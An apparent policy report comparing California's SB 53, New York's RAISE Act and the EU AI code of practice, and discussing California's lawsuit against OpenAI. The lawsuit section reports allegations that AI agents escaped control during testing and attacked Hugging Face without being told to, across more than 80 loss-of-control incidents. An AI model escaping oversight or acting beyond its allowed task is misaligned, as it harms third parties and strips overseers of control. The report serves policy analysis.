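SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third parties were involved in them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

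The law therefore requires a developer to make disclosures and follow its own framework, but not to meet an adequate level of safety. The developer has to describe its approach to capability thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but doesn't have to set sensible thresholds or hire an outside tester. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

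This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promised that experts would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the state could fine it when an expert found one in 90. But the state would struggle to prove that a developer had broken a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the wording OpenAI uses in its Preparedness Framework. It is also unclear which promises the law makes binding. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. A court might enforce those documents and treat the better-known policies as voluntary.

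SB 53's civil penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees can bring their own suits, but only over the whistleblower protections. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, one earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, and another would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, which the final law does not require.

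The definitions also leave gaps that matter for misuse:

- Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who supervises the model throughout an attack on a power grid therefore seems to fall outside this part of the definition.
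- Developers must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer could legally keep quiet, although any harm would come later.
- A jailbreak doesn't count as a reportable incident until it contributes to a catastrophe.

The law is stricter than the companies' own policies in one respect. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so it cannot exclude a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

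New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

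The larger difference is the new office, which can make rules and which the developers fund through a compulsory levy. Large developers must also register with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a license, but the registration covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice spells out how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

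The code goes further than the two state laws. Signatories write a framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases let independent evaluators test it. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The code thus requires adequate safety, but it has the same weakness as the voluntary frameworks, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

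The European Commission has more power than California or New York to challenge a company's answer. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can, from August 2026, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is therefore the closest thing to a regulator that can block a model, although developers don't need its approval before release.

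| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | To the public, with redactions | To the public, with redactions | Mainly to the AI Office |
| Adherence to the company's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Adequate level of safety | No | No | Yes, but by the company's own criteria |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
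| Power to stop a release for safety reasons | No | No | Yes, after the Commission intervenes |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for the Commission's powers |

Federal law could still displace the state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the larger threat is an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 expressly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. On November 10, 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still listed the RAISE Act as taking effect on January 1.

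### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. These laws probably suit the case better than SB 53, under which the attack may not have been a reportable incident because no one died and the damage was far below $1 billion. They also let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices.

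Bonta makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict control of its experiments while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The second is that the experiments themselves endanger the public. If California won on deception alone, a developer could protect itself by promising less, because only the second argument would make inadequate safeguards themselves a source of liability.

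OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. A court has yet to examine the state's allegations.

Even a complete victory for California would settle little about misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and California accepts in its complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models. In a misuse case, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves that defence available. The state could answer that the crime was foreseeable. The developer's own safety framework would be good evidence of this, since it describes such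 crimes in detail. Bonta already argues this way when he points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The suit also shows how little a government may learn after something has gone wrong. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the end of September. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI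 says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is accurate, a regulator needs a standing right to see safety records, because a subpoena after an accident can lead to months of argument.

The fines might be small. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and that could cost much more.

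### Should the law demand more?

The main reason for stronger mandates is that most people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no contract with the developer and cannot take their business elsewhere. Market pressure does little to protect them before an attack, and a $1 million fine adds little more. GovAI argues that Anthropic should push harder for binding rules on all developers if it believes one company cannot contain the danger alone.

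When Governor Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she made the most common objection in her memorandum, that the act imposed "broad compliance obligations" "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection is serious for any law that simply orders companies to be safe. There is no agreement on how much risk is tolerable or how to measure it, so a company could not know in advance whether it was complying, and an official could block almost anything.

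There are also too few people able to check the safeguards. California's lawmakers would have delayed audits until 2030 to let the "nascent industry" of AI auditors, as they called it, grow. Regulators can also be wrong. The Fable suspension cut off legitimate users for nearly three weeks over a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, had given attackers nothing new. A regulator that blocks one model also has no control over a similar one whose weights are already on thousands of computers abroad.

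These objections apply much more strongly to a general power to license models than to compulsory review. A law could require a qualified outsider to see the full evidence on a dangerous model and publish an opinion before release. This would not require agreement on a number for tolerable risk, and it would create the demand for auditors that is now missing. A regulator could then have a narrower power to block a release, for example when a company refuses the review or has not fixed a known universal jailbreak. Amodei's plan for legislation also combines outside testing with a power to block, though that power applies to training.

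A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, which would make vague promises less useful. Another Senate bill provides for third parties to verify that developers follow their frameworks. But the developer would hire the verifier, who would have a reason not to offend a paying client. The state could avoid this conflict by choosing the reviewers itself and paying them from a levy like the one in the RAISE Act.
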